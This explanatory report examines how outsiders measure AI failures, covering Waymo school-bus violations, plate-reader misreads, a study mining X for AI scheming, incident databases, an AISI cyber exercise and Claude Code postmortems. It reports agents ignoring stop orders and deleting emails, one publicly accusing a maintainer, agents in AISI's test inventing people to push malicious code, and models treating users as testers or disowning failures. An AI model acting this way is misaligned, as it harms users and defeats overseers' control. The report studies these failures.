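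The district disputed that the fault was fixed. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), a letter from its lawyers dated 20 November, counts 19 violations since the start of the school year. Five of them came after Waymo wrote on 5 November that updates were in place. Those five are weak evidence against the fix, because some cars did not get it until 17 November. Later violations are much stronger evidence. Fox 7 Austin lists four, on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, which brought the district's total to 24. Another followed on 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus*. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the roads while children were travelling to and from school. Waymo refused, and Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall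 to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company believed its fixes were sufficient.

In early December the district also lent Waymo seven buses and a car park for a four-hour test with two cars. According to School Transportation News, the district's transport director said "another two or three violations" came afterwards. The test was too short to show much, because the whole fleet had been averaging only about 1.5 recorded violations a week on real streets. Two cars could easily go four hours without a violation even if the fault was still present.

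### Did the fix work?

A single violation after a fix shows that the fix did not eliminate the failure, but determining whether it reduced the failure requires comparing rates, and the public data are limited. The district recorded five more violations between 20 November and the middle of January, a period with roughly five weeks of school. At the old rate of 1.5 a week, it would have expected seven or eight. If the rate had not changed, the probability of five or fewer would be about 24 per cent, so the count is consistent both with Waymo's statement that it had seen "material improvement" and with no improvement at all.

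On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a second inquiry to examine the fix. NHTSA states that most of the incidents found in its first investigation happened after 17 November 2025. The new inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, and schools in Atlanta recorded six violations, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

NHTSA says most of the Waymo school bus incidents it counted came after the software fix, but that majority cannot come from Austin's published count alone. The district already knew of 16 of its 24 violations by 18 November, so at most about eight came after the fix. NHTSA must be counting other incidents, perhaps from other cities or from Waymo's own data. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that NHTSA keeps the total confidential. The majority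 is also hard to interpret without knowing how long each period was and how many stopped buses the cars met. There were more months after the fix than before it, so even a lower rate could produce more incidents.

Waymo replied that it has received no citations since March, a claim Bot Mutiny could not check. If true, this is fairly strong evidence that something improved, because even one citation every two weeks would have meant about ten over the roughly twenty school weeks from April to early November. But a car gets a citation only if a camera or police officer records the violation, and most places where Waymo operates may have fewer cameras than Austin.

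The film is much less useful for attribution. On 12 January, a Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a bus. According to the preliminary account in the National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car then sent a query to a remote assistant, a person who advises the cars from a distance, about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. On film, this looks like the fault that Waymo had recalled, but the immediate cause was the assistant's mistake. The investigators could learn this because Waymo is a party to the investigation, whereas the school district could not have learned it from its cameras alone.

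Koopman, an engineer who has worked on automated vehicle safety for about 30 years, doubts that the recall report described the whole fault, even in the earlier cases. Koopman notes in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that in many of the videos the car never visibly stopped or slowed, which does not fit an account of cars that yielded and then moved off too early.

### A good average and a repeated failure

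Waymo answers criticism of this kind by pointing to its overall record. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, November 2026) reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, which found that its cars were involved in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Waymo supplied the mileage figures and chose the comparison. Still, crashes that injure people tend to leave police and insurance records, so they are harder to undercount than most failures.

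Both this figure and the bus videos can be right. Let $h_s$ be the share of human drivers' injury crashes that happen in situation $s$, and $r_s$ Waymo's crash rate in that situation divided by the human rate. If Waymo's cars meet each situation as often as human drivers do, its overall rate relative to theirs is

$$R = \sum_s h_s\,r_s.$$

Suppose that one injury crash in 1,000 happens beside a stopped school bus, that Waymo's injury crash rate there is ten times the human rate, and that its rate everywhere else is 17 per cent of the human rate. Then $R = 0.999 \times 0.17 + 0.001 \times 10 \approx 0.18$, which is still 82 per cent fewer crashes. A serious fault in a rare situation would barely change the average. Waymo's actual illegal passes would not have changed it at all, because they had caused no collisions when Waymo filed the recall.

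The average also pools many versions of the software. Waymo traces the fault to one release, so the millions of miles its cars drove on earlier versions are not evidence about that release. Koopman makes the same objection and argues that a robotaxi should match a careful and competent human driver in each specific situation. The cars failed to meet both that standard and the standard set by Texas law, regardless of their average.

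It is less certain whether Waymo's cars did worse than human drivers at stopping for buses. Austin's cameras led to more than 7,000 citations, 24 of them for Waymo cars. Koopman divides those 24 by a local fleet of about 200 cars to get 12 per cent, and puts the figure for human drivers at around 1 per cent. But a taxi is on the road for much more of the day than a private car. If each Waymo car encountered ten times as many stopped buses as a private car, most of the difference would disappear. A fair comparison would divide citations by the number of encounters with stopped buses, which the published counts do not include.

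Repeat violations are a better comparison. About 98 per cent of the drivers the district cited in the first semester did not get a second citation, according to its police. Waymo's cars share their software, so correcting their behavior requires an update to the whole fleet, and the first update did not stop the violations.

### What a 71 per cent misread rate measures

The denominator is an even bigger problem with automated licence-plate readers. These cameras photograph passing cars, and software reads the plates and checks them against a list of stolen or wanted vehicles. Jalopnik's *Flock Cameras In This California Town* compares the experience of Roseville, California, in 2023 and 2024 with claims by Flock, which makes the cameras, that its system is 93 to 99 per cent accurate.

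The Roseville Police Department counted 1,427 alerts for stolen vehicles or felonies, of which 1,011 were misreads and 416 were correct matches, so 71 per cent of the alerts were false. The article's full headline wrongly presents the other 29 per cent as the share of plates read correctly. The count excludes the many plates that the cameras read without setting off an alert.

Flock's claim and Roseville's count may both be correct. Suppose the cameras read a million plates with 99 per cent accuracy and misread 10,000. If one misread in a hundred matches a plate on the list, police get 100 false alerts. If the cameras also correctly read the plates of 41 wanted cars, 71 per cent of the alerts are still false. The same arithmetic makes most of a judge model's flags wrong when failures are rare.

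Roseville's count doesn't measure sensitivity either. Jalopnik reports that the system also missed wanted vehicles, but to calculate sensitivity an investigator would need to know how many drove past the cameras. People could estimate that number by reading a random sample of the photographs and comparing the plates with the list as it stood when each photograph was taken. They would have to do this within 60 days, after which Roseville deletes its plate data.

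The police could label each alert because they check every one before acting on it. A dispatcher compares the photograph with the listed plate and asks the agency that listed the car whether the car is still wanted. An officer must then see the plate in person. The department says no misread led to a stop or an arrest, though this is a report on its own officers rather than on its supplier.

Other police forces have been less careful. In February 2026, a Flock camera in Sherwood, Arkansas, misread a plate, and officers held a couple at gunpoint while their six-week-old baby sat in the car, according to the Institute for Justice's *Dozens of Innocent Motorists Have Been Pulled Over, Detained at Gunpoint* (2026). 404 Media's *LAPD Regularly Pulled Over Innocent People* reports that an audit found Los Angeles police had improperly investigated 161 people in two months after plate readers flagged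 their cars. The harm from a false alert depends largely on whether anyone verifies it.

### Decisions that leave no record

Records like these are among the strongest evidence an outsider can get. The cases come from real use, so the system cannot recognise a test and behave better for it. A bus camera does not share a language model's blind spots, and the developer does not control what it films. The evidence is also easy to explain to a court or a regulator, who can watch the video.

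Most questions people ask chatbots leave no independent record to check the answer against. If someone asks whether to leave a job or how to settle a quarrel with a sister, no public body records what happens next. Even an investigator who found out would not know whether the person had followed the advice, or how things would have gone otherwise. Many such questions also have no single right answer.

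Outsiders can sometimes check parts of an open-ended answer against a record. A court's database shows whether a case that a chatbot cited exists, and a drug's official label gives the permitted dose. An answer can pass every such check and still be bad advice, for instance if the cases are real but do not support the argument. To assess anything that records do not cover, outsiders have to rely on human graders, judge models, or complaints from people who took the advice.

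## Failures found in public posts and incident databases

People who get bad advice from a chatbot or lose files to a coding agent often post public complaints with screenshots. These complaints come from real use and cover every developer's products, so researchers have begun to collect them automatically. Older projects gather reports of AI failures from the news. Both methods depend on somebody noticing a failure and choosing to report it, which makes their totals hard to interpret.

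### Searching X for misbehaving AI

For *Scheming in the wild* (2026), Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs searched the social network X for transcripts of AI systems deceiving their users or defying instructions. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) funded the study, and the three researchers work at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank. They looked for *scheming*, the covert pursuit of goals that differ from those of a model's users or developers. They also counted "scheming-related" behaviour that is only covert or only misaligned, such as an agent openly ignoring an order to stop.

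The search covered posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 and had four steps.

1. A script collected posts that mentioned an AI system, contained a word suggesting deception or shock, and included an image or a link to a shared chat.
2. A cheap language model discarded posts that were clearly irrelevant. Its instructions told it to keep anything borderline.
3. Claude Opus 4.6 read the remaining posts, including the text in their images, and scored the evidence from 0 to 9. Its instructions told it to choose the lower score when unsure, to treat doubtful cases as ordinary errors, and to give 0 to any post without a transcript.
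4. Software merged posts about the same event, keeping only posts that scored 5 or more.

| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Posts collected | 3,391,950 |
| Kept by the cheap model | 183,420 |
| Scored 5 or more | 895 |
| Separate incidents | 698 |

A score of 5 means that a transcript or screenshot seems to show misalignment or concealment, and that ordinary explanations are less plausible. The evidence may still be partial, the behaviour minor or the source somewhat doubtful.

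Merging made a large difference because 112 of the 895 posts were about one event in February 2026. An agent built with OpenClaw, an open-source framework, kept deleting emails belonging to Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, despite her orders to stop. The software grouped posts with similar wording, then posts about the same product doing the same type of thing within 60 days. The second rule wrongly linked six posts about Claude deleting six different people's data. A final review of all groups of three or more posts separated them. The paper calls this review manual but lists Claude Opus 4.6 as the tool used.

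### How many of the incidents are real

Separate evidence confirms some of the incidents. In the only incident that scored 8, an OpenClaw agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used charting library. When a maintainer rejected the change, the agent published a blog post accusing him of prejudice. The maintainer wrote his own account, and the agent's owner later shared its system prompt, which did not explicitly call for such behaviour.

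For many of the others, the main evidence is a screenshot and a model's opinion of it. To find out how good that opinion was, two experts scored 52 posts, which the researchers had chosen to include both real examples and irrelevant posts. Nine models then scored the same posts. The measure of agreement was a weighted kappa,

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}},$$

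where $O_{ij}$ is the number of posts that one rater scored $i$ and the other $j$, and $E_{ij}$ is the number expected if the two sets of scores were unrelated. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance gives 0. The two experts had a kappa of 0.70 with each other. Opus 4.6, the best of the nine models, had 0.77 with the experts' consensus.

This does not show that Opus judges better than an expert. The consensus was usually the average of two scores, which is less noisy than either score alone, so it is easier to agree with. Choosing the best of nine models on the same 52 posts also makes Opus's result look slightly better than it is.

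Kappa is also a poor guide to the number of incidents, which depends on how many posts score 5 or higher. A judge that always scored exactly one point higher than the experts would still have a kappa of about 0.95 if the experts' scores had a standard deviation of three points, but it would count every post the experts scored 4 as an incident. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, so a threshold of 6 would have left 182.

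The count is even less reliable because failures are rare, so a low error rate can still make most flags false. If Opus wrongly gave 5 or more to just 0.25 per cent of the 183,420 posts, it would produce about 459 false alarms, about half of the 895. Fifty-two posts are too few to rule this out. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 0.25 per cent, people would need to label about 1,200 irrelevant posts and find that Opus gave none of them 5 or more. It would take less work for experts to read a random 100 of the 895, which would estimate the share of false alarms to within about ten percentage points.

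Some screenshots may be forgeries. Shaffer Shane and colleagues say their prompt filters out jokes, advertising and implausible evidence. They also compare their data to the UK's Yellow Card scheme, through which patients report suspected side effects of medicines. Individual reports can be wrong, but together they are still useful. The comparison is reasonable for discovering new problems but less so for counting them, because a plausibility filter lets the most convincing forgeries through. The researchers recommend relying more on links to shared chats, which they say users cannot doctor. However, screenshots can show agents working outside a chat window, where many of the reported incidents happened.

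A genuine transcript can also show an ordinary mistake. In one case, a user asked Google's coding tool Antigravity to clear a cache, and it erased a whole drive, including years of photographs. The paper acknowledges that misunderstood instructions may explain the most harmful incidents, including this one, better than scheming does. Either explanation describes a failure, but the developer would need to fix each cause differently.

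These doubts matter less for showing that a behaviour exists, because one verified case is enough. The posts also suggest behaviours that researchers had not thought to test. In several transcripts, Gemini's written reasoning treated an ordinary user as a tester and included plans for making a good impression. Auditors already worry about models recognising tests, and experiments could now check whether models also mistake ordinary use for a test. Finding no examples of a behaviour is much weaker evidence. The search found no model deliberately underperforming on a test, but X users could rarely see that.

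### Why the count rose

The number of incidents rose from 65 in the first 32 days of the study to 319 in the last 32, a factor of 4.9. Over the same period, the number of posts that passed the cheap model's screening rose by a factor of 1.7, from 31,159 to about 53,400, and the number that mentioned AI with any negative reaction rose by a factor of 1.3.

A constant rate of false alarms cannot explain most of the rise. In the first period, incidents made up about 0.21 per cent of the screened posts, so the false-alarm rate can hardly have been higher than that. At the same rate, the last period would have produced about 111 false incidents, leaving more than 200 unexplained. False alarms could explain those only if the false-alarm rate rose, perhaps because more people were posting screenshots of agents, whose errors are easy to mistake for disobedience.

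Even if every incident is genuine, the models may not have become more likely to misbehave. Apart from false alarms and posts that the search misses,

$$\text{reported incidents} = U \times p \times r,$$

where $U$ is the number of tasks people give to AI systems, $p$ is the share in which the system misbehaves, and $r$ is the share of those that somebody posts. If use trebled and readiness to post rose by 63 per cent, reports would rise by a factor of 4.9 with no change in $p$. The comparison with related posts partly allows for changes in $r$, but not for a shift from chatbots to agents, which have more chances to delete files or ignore orders. OpenClaw appeared in November 2025. By early 2026 people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of tools for agents, according to Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*. The story of Yue's emails also spread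 during the last period and may have encouraged other users to post their own.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate these causes because they do not know how many interactions went well. They think the true number of incidents is almost certainly higher than their count, since many users do not recognise such behaviour or may not share their employer's transcripts. They are probably right about the worldwide total, but their count is not a lower or upper bound, because it omits unreported cases and includes false alarms.

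The Centre now runs the search continuously as the Loss of Control Observatory. Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026) reports that the Observatory recorded 306 incidents in July 2026, up from 158 in June, and 1,664 in the year so far. The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high as researchers warn* (2026) reports the researchers' warning that the figures are incomplete because they rely on X.

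The "record high" in that headline is doubtful. July's 306 is slightly lower than the study's 319 for 32 days in February and March, so either the observatory has changed how it counts or July only matched an earlier peak. June also had unusually few incidents. If the yearly total runs to the end of July, the first five months averaged 240 incidents each, and much of the July increase was a return to the usual level.

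A sudden jump is still a good reason to investigate. Researchers could sort the July posts by product and version, see whether one release accounts for the increase, and test that release directly. A slow rise over several months is much harder to use, because a growing number of users can produce the same pattern.

### Databases built from the news

The AI Incident Database is a public catalogue of harms and near misses, and anyone can submit a report. Its editors group reports of the same event under a numbered incident. Most incident titles describe what a system "reportedly" or "allegedly" did, so an entry usually records a claim rather than a verified failure.

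*AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 148 incidents that the database added from May to July 2026, 37 per cent more than the 108 in Atherton's roundup for November 2025 to January 2026. The increase is a poor guide to how often AI fails, because the totals depend on what the editors have been researching. About 15 of the 148 incidents concern Kosovo, because Atherton noticed reports of AI-generated videos around its election and then worked backwards through the local press. The batch also includes older events, such as a wrongful arrest in Maryland in 2021.

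The database can be slow to add cases. Yue's agent failed on 23 February, and X users posted about it 112 times within 17 days, but the case did not get its database number, 1542, until the batch that began in May. The two accounts of the failure also differ. According to the X study's summary, the agent deleted or archived hundreds of emails, but according to the database's title for the case, it "reportedly tried to delete" them.

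News coverage also favours deaths, celebrities and stories that are easy to tell. Only 11 of the 148 new incidents are in the group for agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse, and several of those are about criminals using AI. The observatory counted 158 incidents in June alone. Much of that gap comes from different thresholds, since the observatory can count a deleted folder, which would seldom make the news. The database is the better source for scams and fake videos, which produce no transcript of a misbehaving agent.

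Others use automation to analyse the database. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a project in which language models sort the incident reports under five classification schemes, without a person reviewing each result. MIT therefore ran a pilot study comparing eight models with two expert reviewers. Such a check can show whether a model labels the reports correctly, but it cannot correct for events that were never reported.

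The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, automates more of the process. The OECD says its monitor takes articles from Event Registry, a news collection service, and processes them by computer. Several articles can belong to one event. AI writes a summary of the event and the reason for classifying it as an *incident*, where harm has occurred, or a *hazard*, where harm might occur. By the end of October 2026, the monitor held about 18,700 incidents and hazards, roughly eleven times as many as the AI Incident Database.

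Some of that difference comes from a very broad idea of harm. One entry in the OECD monitor is about the bank Barclays cutting 5 per cent of its workforce after AI made some of its work more efficient. The monitor classifies this as an incident because, according to its AI-generated reasoning, people lost their jobs. The AI appears to have worked as intended, so the event would not count as a failure by any technical specification. Another entry is based on a viral Reddit post about layoffs at a software company not named in the summary.

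The unit of counting also varies. The OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) is a single entry covering all 306 incidents the observatory recorded in July, so someone counting entries would count them as one event. The monitor also compares incidents with all AI news. Incidents have recently attracted more coverage but have fallen as a share of AI news. This comparison adjusts for journalists' interest in AI, but not for how much people use it.

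### Failures that only the logs reveal

The public may see only a small share of failures. Matias and Zhang report that after an OpenAI security test went wrong in the summer of 2026 and a model compromised another AI company's systems, other developers found similar incidents that had not been discovered or disclosed before. *AI*, a newsletter post (Parekh, 2026), cites a September Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of episodes. These cannot be compared directly with the observatory's 1,664 incidents, because many may be trivial or may have happened during training and testing, where no customer could have seen them.

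AISI, which funds the observatory, had its own incident during a cybersecurity exercise in which agents had to break into a simulated network. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. On 28 July 2026, its security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. AISI stopped the runs within an hour, then reviewed all of them with automated transcript scanning and expert reading.

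Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure a maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

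Unlike the observatory, AISI knows how many runs went well, so it can calculate a rate. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21 per cent. But the runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and reused. Some prompts were also misconfigured, which made the task appear to have no legitimate solution. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely this behaviour is elsewhere, or how far the agent believed it was in a fictional test.

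Parts of this incident were visible on GitHub, which hosted the project. The maintainer challenged the code there, and a member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it in an isolated environment. They detected the attack and could verify that the code was harmful, but they probably could not have learned from the public page alone which model was behind the fake identities, or that the attack came from a government test.

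### Counting Grok's images

Outsiders can estimate how often a system fails from public posts when the posts are the system's own output. In late December 2025, users of X began asking Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs. Grok posted the resulting images publicly, so outsiders could sample them at random without waiting for victims to complain. Some of the images showed children, and such images are illegal in many countries.

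Three groups counted Grok's sexualized images in different ways. In *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (5 January 2026), the French nonprofit AI Forensics analysed over 20,000 images and 50,000 requests. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, took a random sample of 20,000 from the about 4.6 million images Grok had made over 11 days, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. The New York Times (2026) used one AI model to find women in 525,000 images and another to judge whether an image was sexual, and journalists checked a selection.

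| Who counted | Images examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | Over 20,000 | 53% showed people in minimal attire |
| CCDH | 20,000, at random | 65% sexualised |
| The New York Times | 525,000 | 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days |

CCDH's table, which appears in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, counts 12,995 sexualised images in the sample. The extrapolation is simple:

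$$4.6 \text{ million} \times \frac{12{,}995}{20{,}000} \approx 3.0 \text{ million}.$$

Because the sample is so large, the sampling error is only about 30,000 images either way. The table's figure of 3,002,712 is therefore more precise than the method allows, but sampling error hardly affects the rounded estimate of 3 million.

Classification errors also have little effect on the estimate for such a common category. If an AI model missed 5 per cent of the sexualised images and wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the others, the mistakes would nearly cancel out, and the true share would still be about 65 per cent. The definition matters more, since "minimal attire" could include an ordinary beach photograph.

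Images of children are much rarer, so small errors have a large effect. CCDH found 101 in its sample, which gives an estimated total of about 23,000, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 19,000 to 28,000 allowing only for sampling error. A false-alarm rate of 0.25 per cent would account for half of the 101. The table calls the analysis "AI-assisted", but a CCDH spokesperson told South West Londoner (*Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images*) that the sample was manually reviewed. Both descriptions can be true if people checked the AI's classifications, and checking 101 images would have been easy. If they checked only the images the AI had flagged, the estimate would probably be too low, because they would not have seen the ones it missed.

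AI Forensics, which used Google's Gemini to estimate ages, reported that 2 per cent of images showed someone who appeared to be 18 or younger. This does not contradict CCDH's 0.5 per cent, because the AI Forensics figure includes 18-year-olds and people who were not sexualised.

The estimates of scale agree fairly well. CCDH's total is equivalent to about 11,400 sexualised images an hour, and the Times's, which counts only images of women, to about 8,300. Lawfare cites researchers who put requests for undressed images at 6,700 an hour. Since the groups used different methods and definitions, an error in one classifier is unlikely to explain the size of all three estimates.

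None of these counts shows how often Grok refused such requests, because a sample of finished images excludes refusals. An image also can't show whether the person in it consented. CCDH estimated that Grok made 3 million sexualised images, and many of them were surely non-consensual, but the AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) describes all 3 million as non-consensual.

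X restricted the feature on 14 January, though Engadget reported that the separate Grok app could still undress pictures of real people. If users keep the app's images private, outsiders cannot sample them as they can public posts. Public posts can also be difficult to study. Marsh of AlgorithmWatch writes in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked the organisation's research into sexualised images on the network, a problem that extends well beyond Grok.

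## Case reports of failures users found and developers confirmed

Sometimes a developer investigates its users' complaints, finds a fault and publishes an account of it, called a *postmortem*. Readers can then compare outsiders' findings with the developer's explanation. Anthropic has published two detailed postmortems about Claude. OpenAI and xAI have disclosed less about failures of ChatGPT and Grok.

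### Claude, August to September 2025

According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, some users began to complain in early August 2025 that Claude's answers had got worse. The outside evidence consisted of individual reports that seemed to contradict one another, since some people had constant trouble and others had none. Anthropic could not at first distinguish these reports from the usual level of complaints. It opened an investigation in late August, when the complaints kept growing, and found three faults in its servers and their software.

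| Fault | Dates | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests went to servers set up for very long inputs | From 5 August, with a fix rolled out from 4 September | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| A wrong setting made unlikely tokens probable, so Thai or Chinese characters could appear in English answers | 25 August to 2 September | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4; no share given |
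| A compiler error sometimes removed the most likely token from consideration | About 25 August to 4 September, or 12 September for Opus 3 | Haiku 3.5 confirmed, others suspected; no share given |

The share of requests affected is a poor guide to what any one user experienced. Once the first fault had sent a user to the wrong server, the user's follow-up messages tended to go there too. If they had always done so, a fault affecting 0.8 per cent of requests would have given one user in 125 only degraded answers and the rest none. A tester with a single account would have had a 99.2 per cent chance of missing the fault, regardless of the number of questions asked. In practice the routing was less rigid, and about 30 per cent of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server.

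Anthropic's own tests missed the faults because their scores were noisy and because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so it could still finish a task despite the faults. Complaints jumped on 29 August, when a routine change to how Anthropic spreads requests across servers sent many more requests to the wrong servers. Users knew the date but did not know about the change, and Anthropic did not immediately connect the change to the complaints.

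Privacy rules also slowed the search. Anthropic limits its engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback, so the engineers who needed to reproduce the bad answers could not freely read the ones users had seen.

Users could not have found the compiler error. It appeared or disappeared depending on which operations had run before it and whether debugging tools were on. A workaround from December 2024 hid the error until August 2025, when Anthropic removed the workaround because it believed it had fixed the underlying problem.

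This is also the best supported of the three causes, because Anthropic gave the engineers who developed the faulty operation a short program that reproduces the error. Anthropic could not reproduce the error on Sonnet 4 but withdrew the code there as a precaution. Nobody outside the company can check the shares of requests in the table.

The routing fault lasted 30 days on Anthropic's own service, and about three weeks of that passed before the investigation began.

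### Claude Code, March to April 2026

Outsiders had much better evidence of the next episode, because Claude Code saves a record of every session on the user's computer. Users had been complaining since early March. On 2 April, according to *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, filed a public report on GitHub. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* quotes her as writing that her team had noticed the decline from February and had searched months of logs for the cause.

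*Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026) covers 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls between 30 January and 1 April. The logs belonged to Ben Vanik, an engineer who used Claude Code to work on a compiler, though most accounts credit Laurenzo with the analysis. Claude Opus 4.6, the model under suspicion, wrote up the results.

| Measure | 30 Jan – 12 Feb | 13 Feb – 7 Mar | 8 – 23 Mar | 24 Mar – 1 Apr |
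|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 1.6–2.0 |
| Edits to a file Claude had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% | not given |
| Reversals such as "oh wait", per 1,000 tool calls | 8.2 | 15.9 | 21.0 | 26.6 |
| Interruptions by the user, per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 | 11.4 |

The first two rows are the most useful because they come from counting tool calls, which requires no judge model, and because an agent that changes files without reading them is likely to break something.

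Vanik also estimated how deeply the model had reasoned. Claude Code saves each piece of reasoning as a block that contains text and a long code called a signature. From early March, the text began to disappear from the saved blocks, but the signatures remained. In 7,146 blocks that had both, signature length and text length had a correlation of 0.971, so the length of a signature could indicate the length of the missing text. By this estimate, the median text length fell from about 2,200 characters in early February to 720 in late February and 560 in the first days of March, and was about 600 after 12 March.

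The measure of early stopping is much weaker. Vanik wrote a script that blocked Claude from stopping when its last message contained phrases such as "good stopping point" or "existing bug". According to the write-up, the script fired 173 times from 8 March and never before that. But Vanik built it in response to the problem, so the earlier zero may only mean that the script did not exist yet. The write-up also counts six times before 8 March when the user had to correct Claude for disowning a failure, which is one of the things the script looks for. The total of 173 is also inconsistent with the breakdowns, which add up to 149 by type and 176 by day. *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026), a blog post about the episode, says the script raised no false alarms, but a bug that Claude calls "existing" may really have existed before.

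Vanik also ran more sessions at once, with one to three in February and five to ten or more across ten projects in March. The baseline is also small, since the percentages imply about 1,160 edits in the first period and 14,900 in the third. The most quoted figure, an 80-fold rise in requests to the model between February and March, can't be right as it stands. It relies on a February count of 1,498 requests for 5,608 user prompts, and a prompt normally produces at least one request. The February request count is probably incomplete.

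### Anthropic's two explanations

Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied on Hacker News on 6 April as bcherny. The write-up had tied the decline to Anthropic hiding the model's reasoning text. Cherny said this changed only what users saw, and pointed to two other changes. The launch of Opus 4.6 on 9 February introduced adaptive thinking, in which the model adjusts how long it reasons. On 3 March, Anthropic lowered the default effort setting to medium. Cherny advised people who wanted more reasoning to raise the setting.

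About five hours later, bcherny changed his explanation. Another user had submitted five bad sessions, and bcherny found that all of them were already set to high effort. Claude had produced no reasoning on the turns where it fabricated information. bcherny suspected that adaptive thinking was the cause and suggested turning it off. The user did so and soon posted more bad sessions, though another user reported a large improvement.

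In public, Anthropic continued to treat the complaints as a matter of settings. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company declined to answer Fortune's questions on the record. A spokesperson denied elsewhere that Anthropic degrades its models to cope with demand. *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (Axios, 2026), published on 16 April, reports that Anthropic responded to questions about the complaints by pointing to Cherny's 6 March post on how to change the effort level. Anthropic later said it had reversed the lower default on 7 April.

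The postmortem appeared on 23 April. In it, Anthropic explains the three faults that MarginLab's daily test had struggled to detect:

- On 4 March (a day later than Cherny had said), it lowered the default effort because long reasoning could make the program look frozen. Its tests had shown only slightly worse results. Most users kept the new default even after Anthropic made the setting more visible.
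- On 26 March, it shipped a feature meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made the feature clear it again on every later turn, so Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had done things.
- On 16 April, it told the model to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100, unless the task needed more.

The bug got past human and automated code reviews. Two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce, and staff took more than a week to find the cause. Anthropic later reran its automated reviewer on the faulty change, this time with the surrounding code. Opus 4.7 found the bug, but Opus 4.6 did not.

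Anthropic traced the third problem by removing lines from the system prompt and rerunning a wider set of tests. One of those tests showed the 3 per cent drop that the company's earlier tests had missed.

### Comparing the logs with the postmortem

The dates fit less well than most commentary suggests.

| Date | What Anthropic changed | What Vanik's logs show |
|---|---|---|
| 9 February | Adaptive thinking becomes the default | 5.2 files read per edit that week, 2.8 the next |
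| 3 or 4 March | Default effort falls to medium | 2.5 files read per edit that week, 2.2 the next |
| 5 to 12 March | Reasoning text disappears from view | Estimated reasoning of 560 characters before, 600 after |
| 26 March | Bug starts to discard earlier reasoning | 11.4 interruptions per 1,000 tool calls from 24 March, up from 5.9 |
| 16 April | Length limits | Nothing, as the logs end on 1 April |

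Most of the drop in how much the model read before editing came in mid-February, over two weeks before the first change in the postmortem. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* concludes that Laurenzo's symptoms align closely with Anthropic's three causes, but none of those causes can explain the February drop. Adaptive thinking could explain it, and so could the new model, Opus 4.6. That model arrived in Claude Code in early February, so the "good" period probably includes work by an older model, and the write-up does not separate the two. A model that reads less before it edits may be worse for a compiler engineer even if nothing is broken.

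The postmortem supports the general complaint that Claude Code got worse in March, partly because of shallower reasoning. But the lower default probably had little to do with what Vanik recorded, since his estimate of reasoning depth barely changed after 4 March. *The Claude Code Nerf* also reports that Laurenzo told Cherny her team had been using maximum effort for some time. If so, a lower default would not have affected them. Laurenzo and Anthropic may have correctly described two different declines.

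The second cause fits better. Reversals and interruptions both rose around the time of the bug, and a model forgetting its reasons could plausibly cause both. Vanik could test this further using his logs, which should record which sessions had sat idle for more than an hour. If the bug was the cause, only those sessions should have deteriorated after 26 March.

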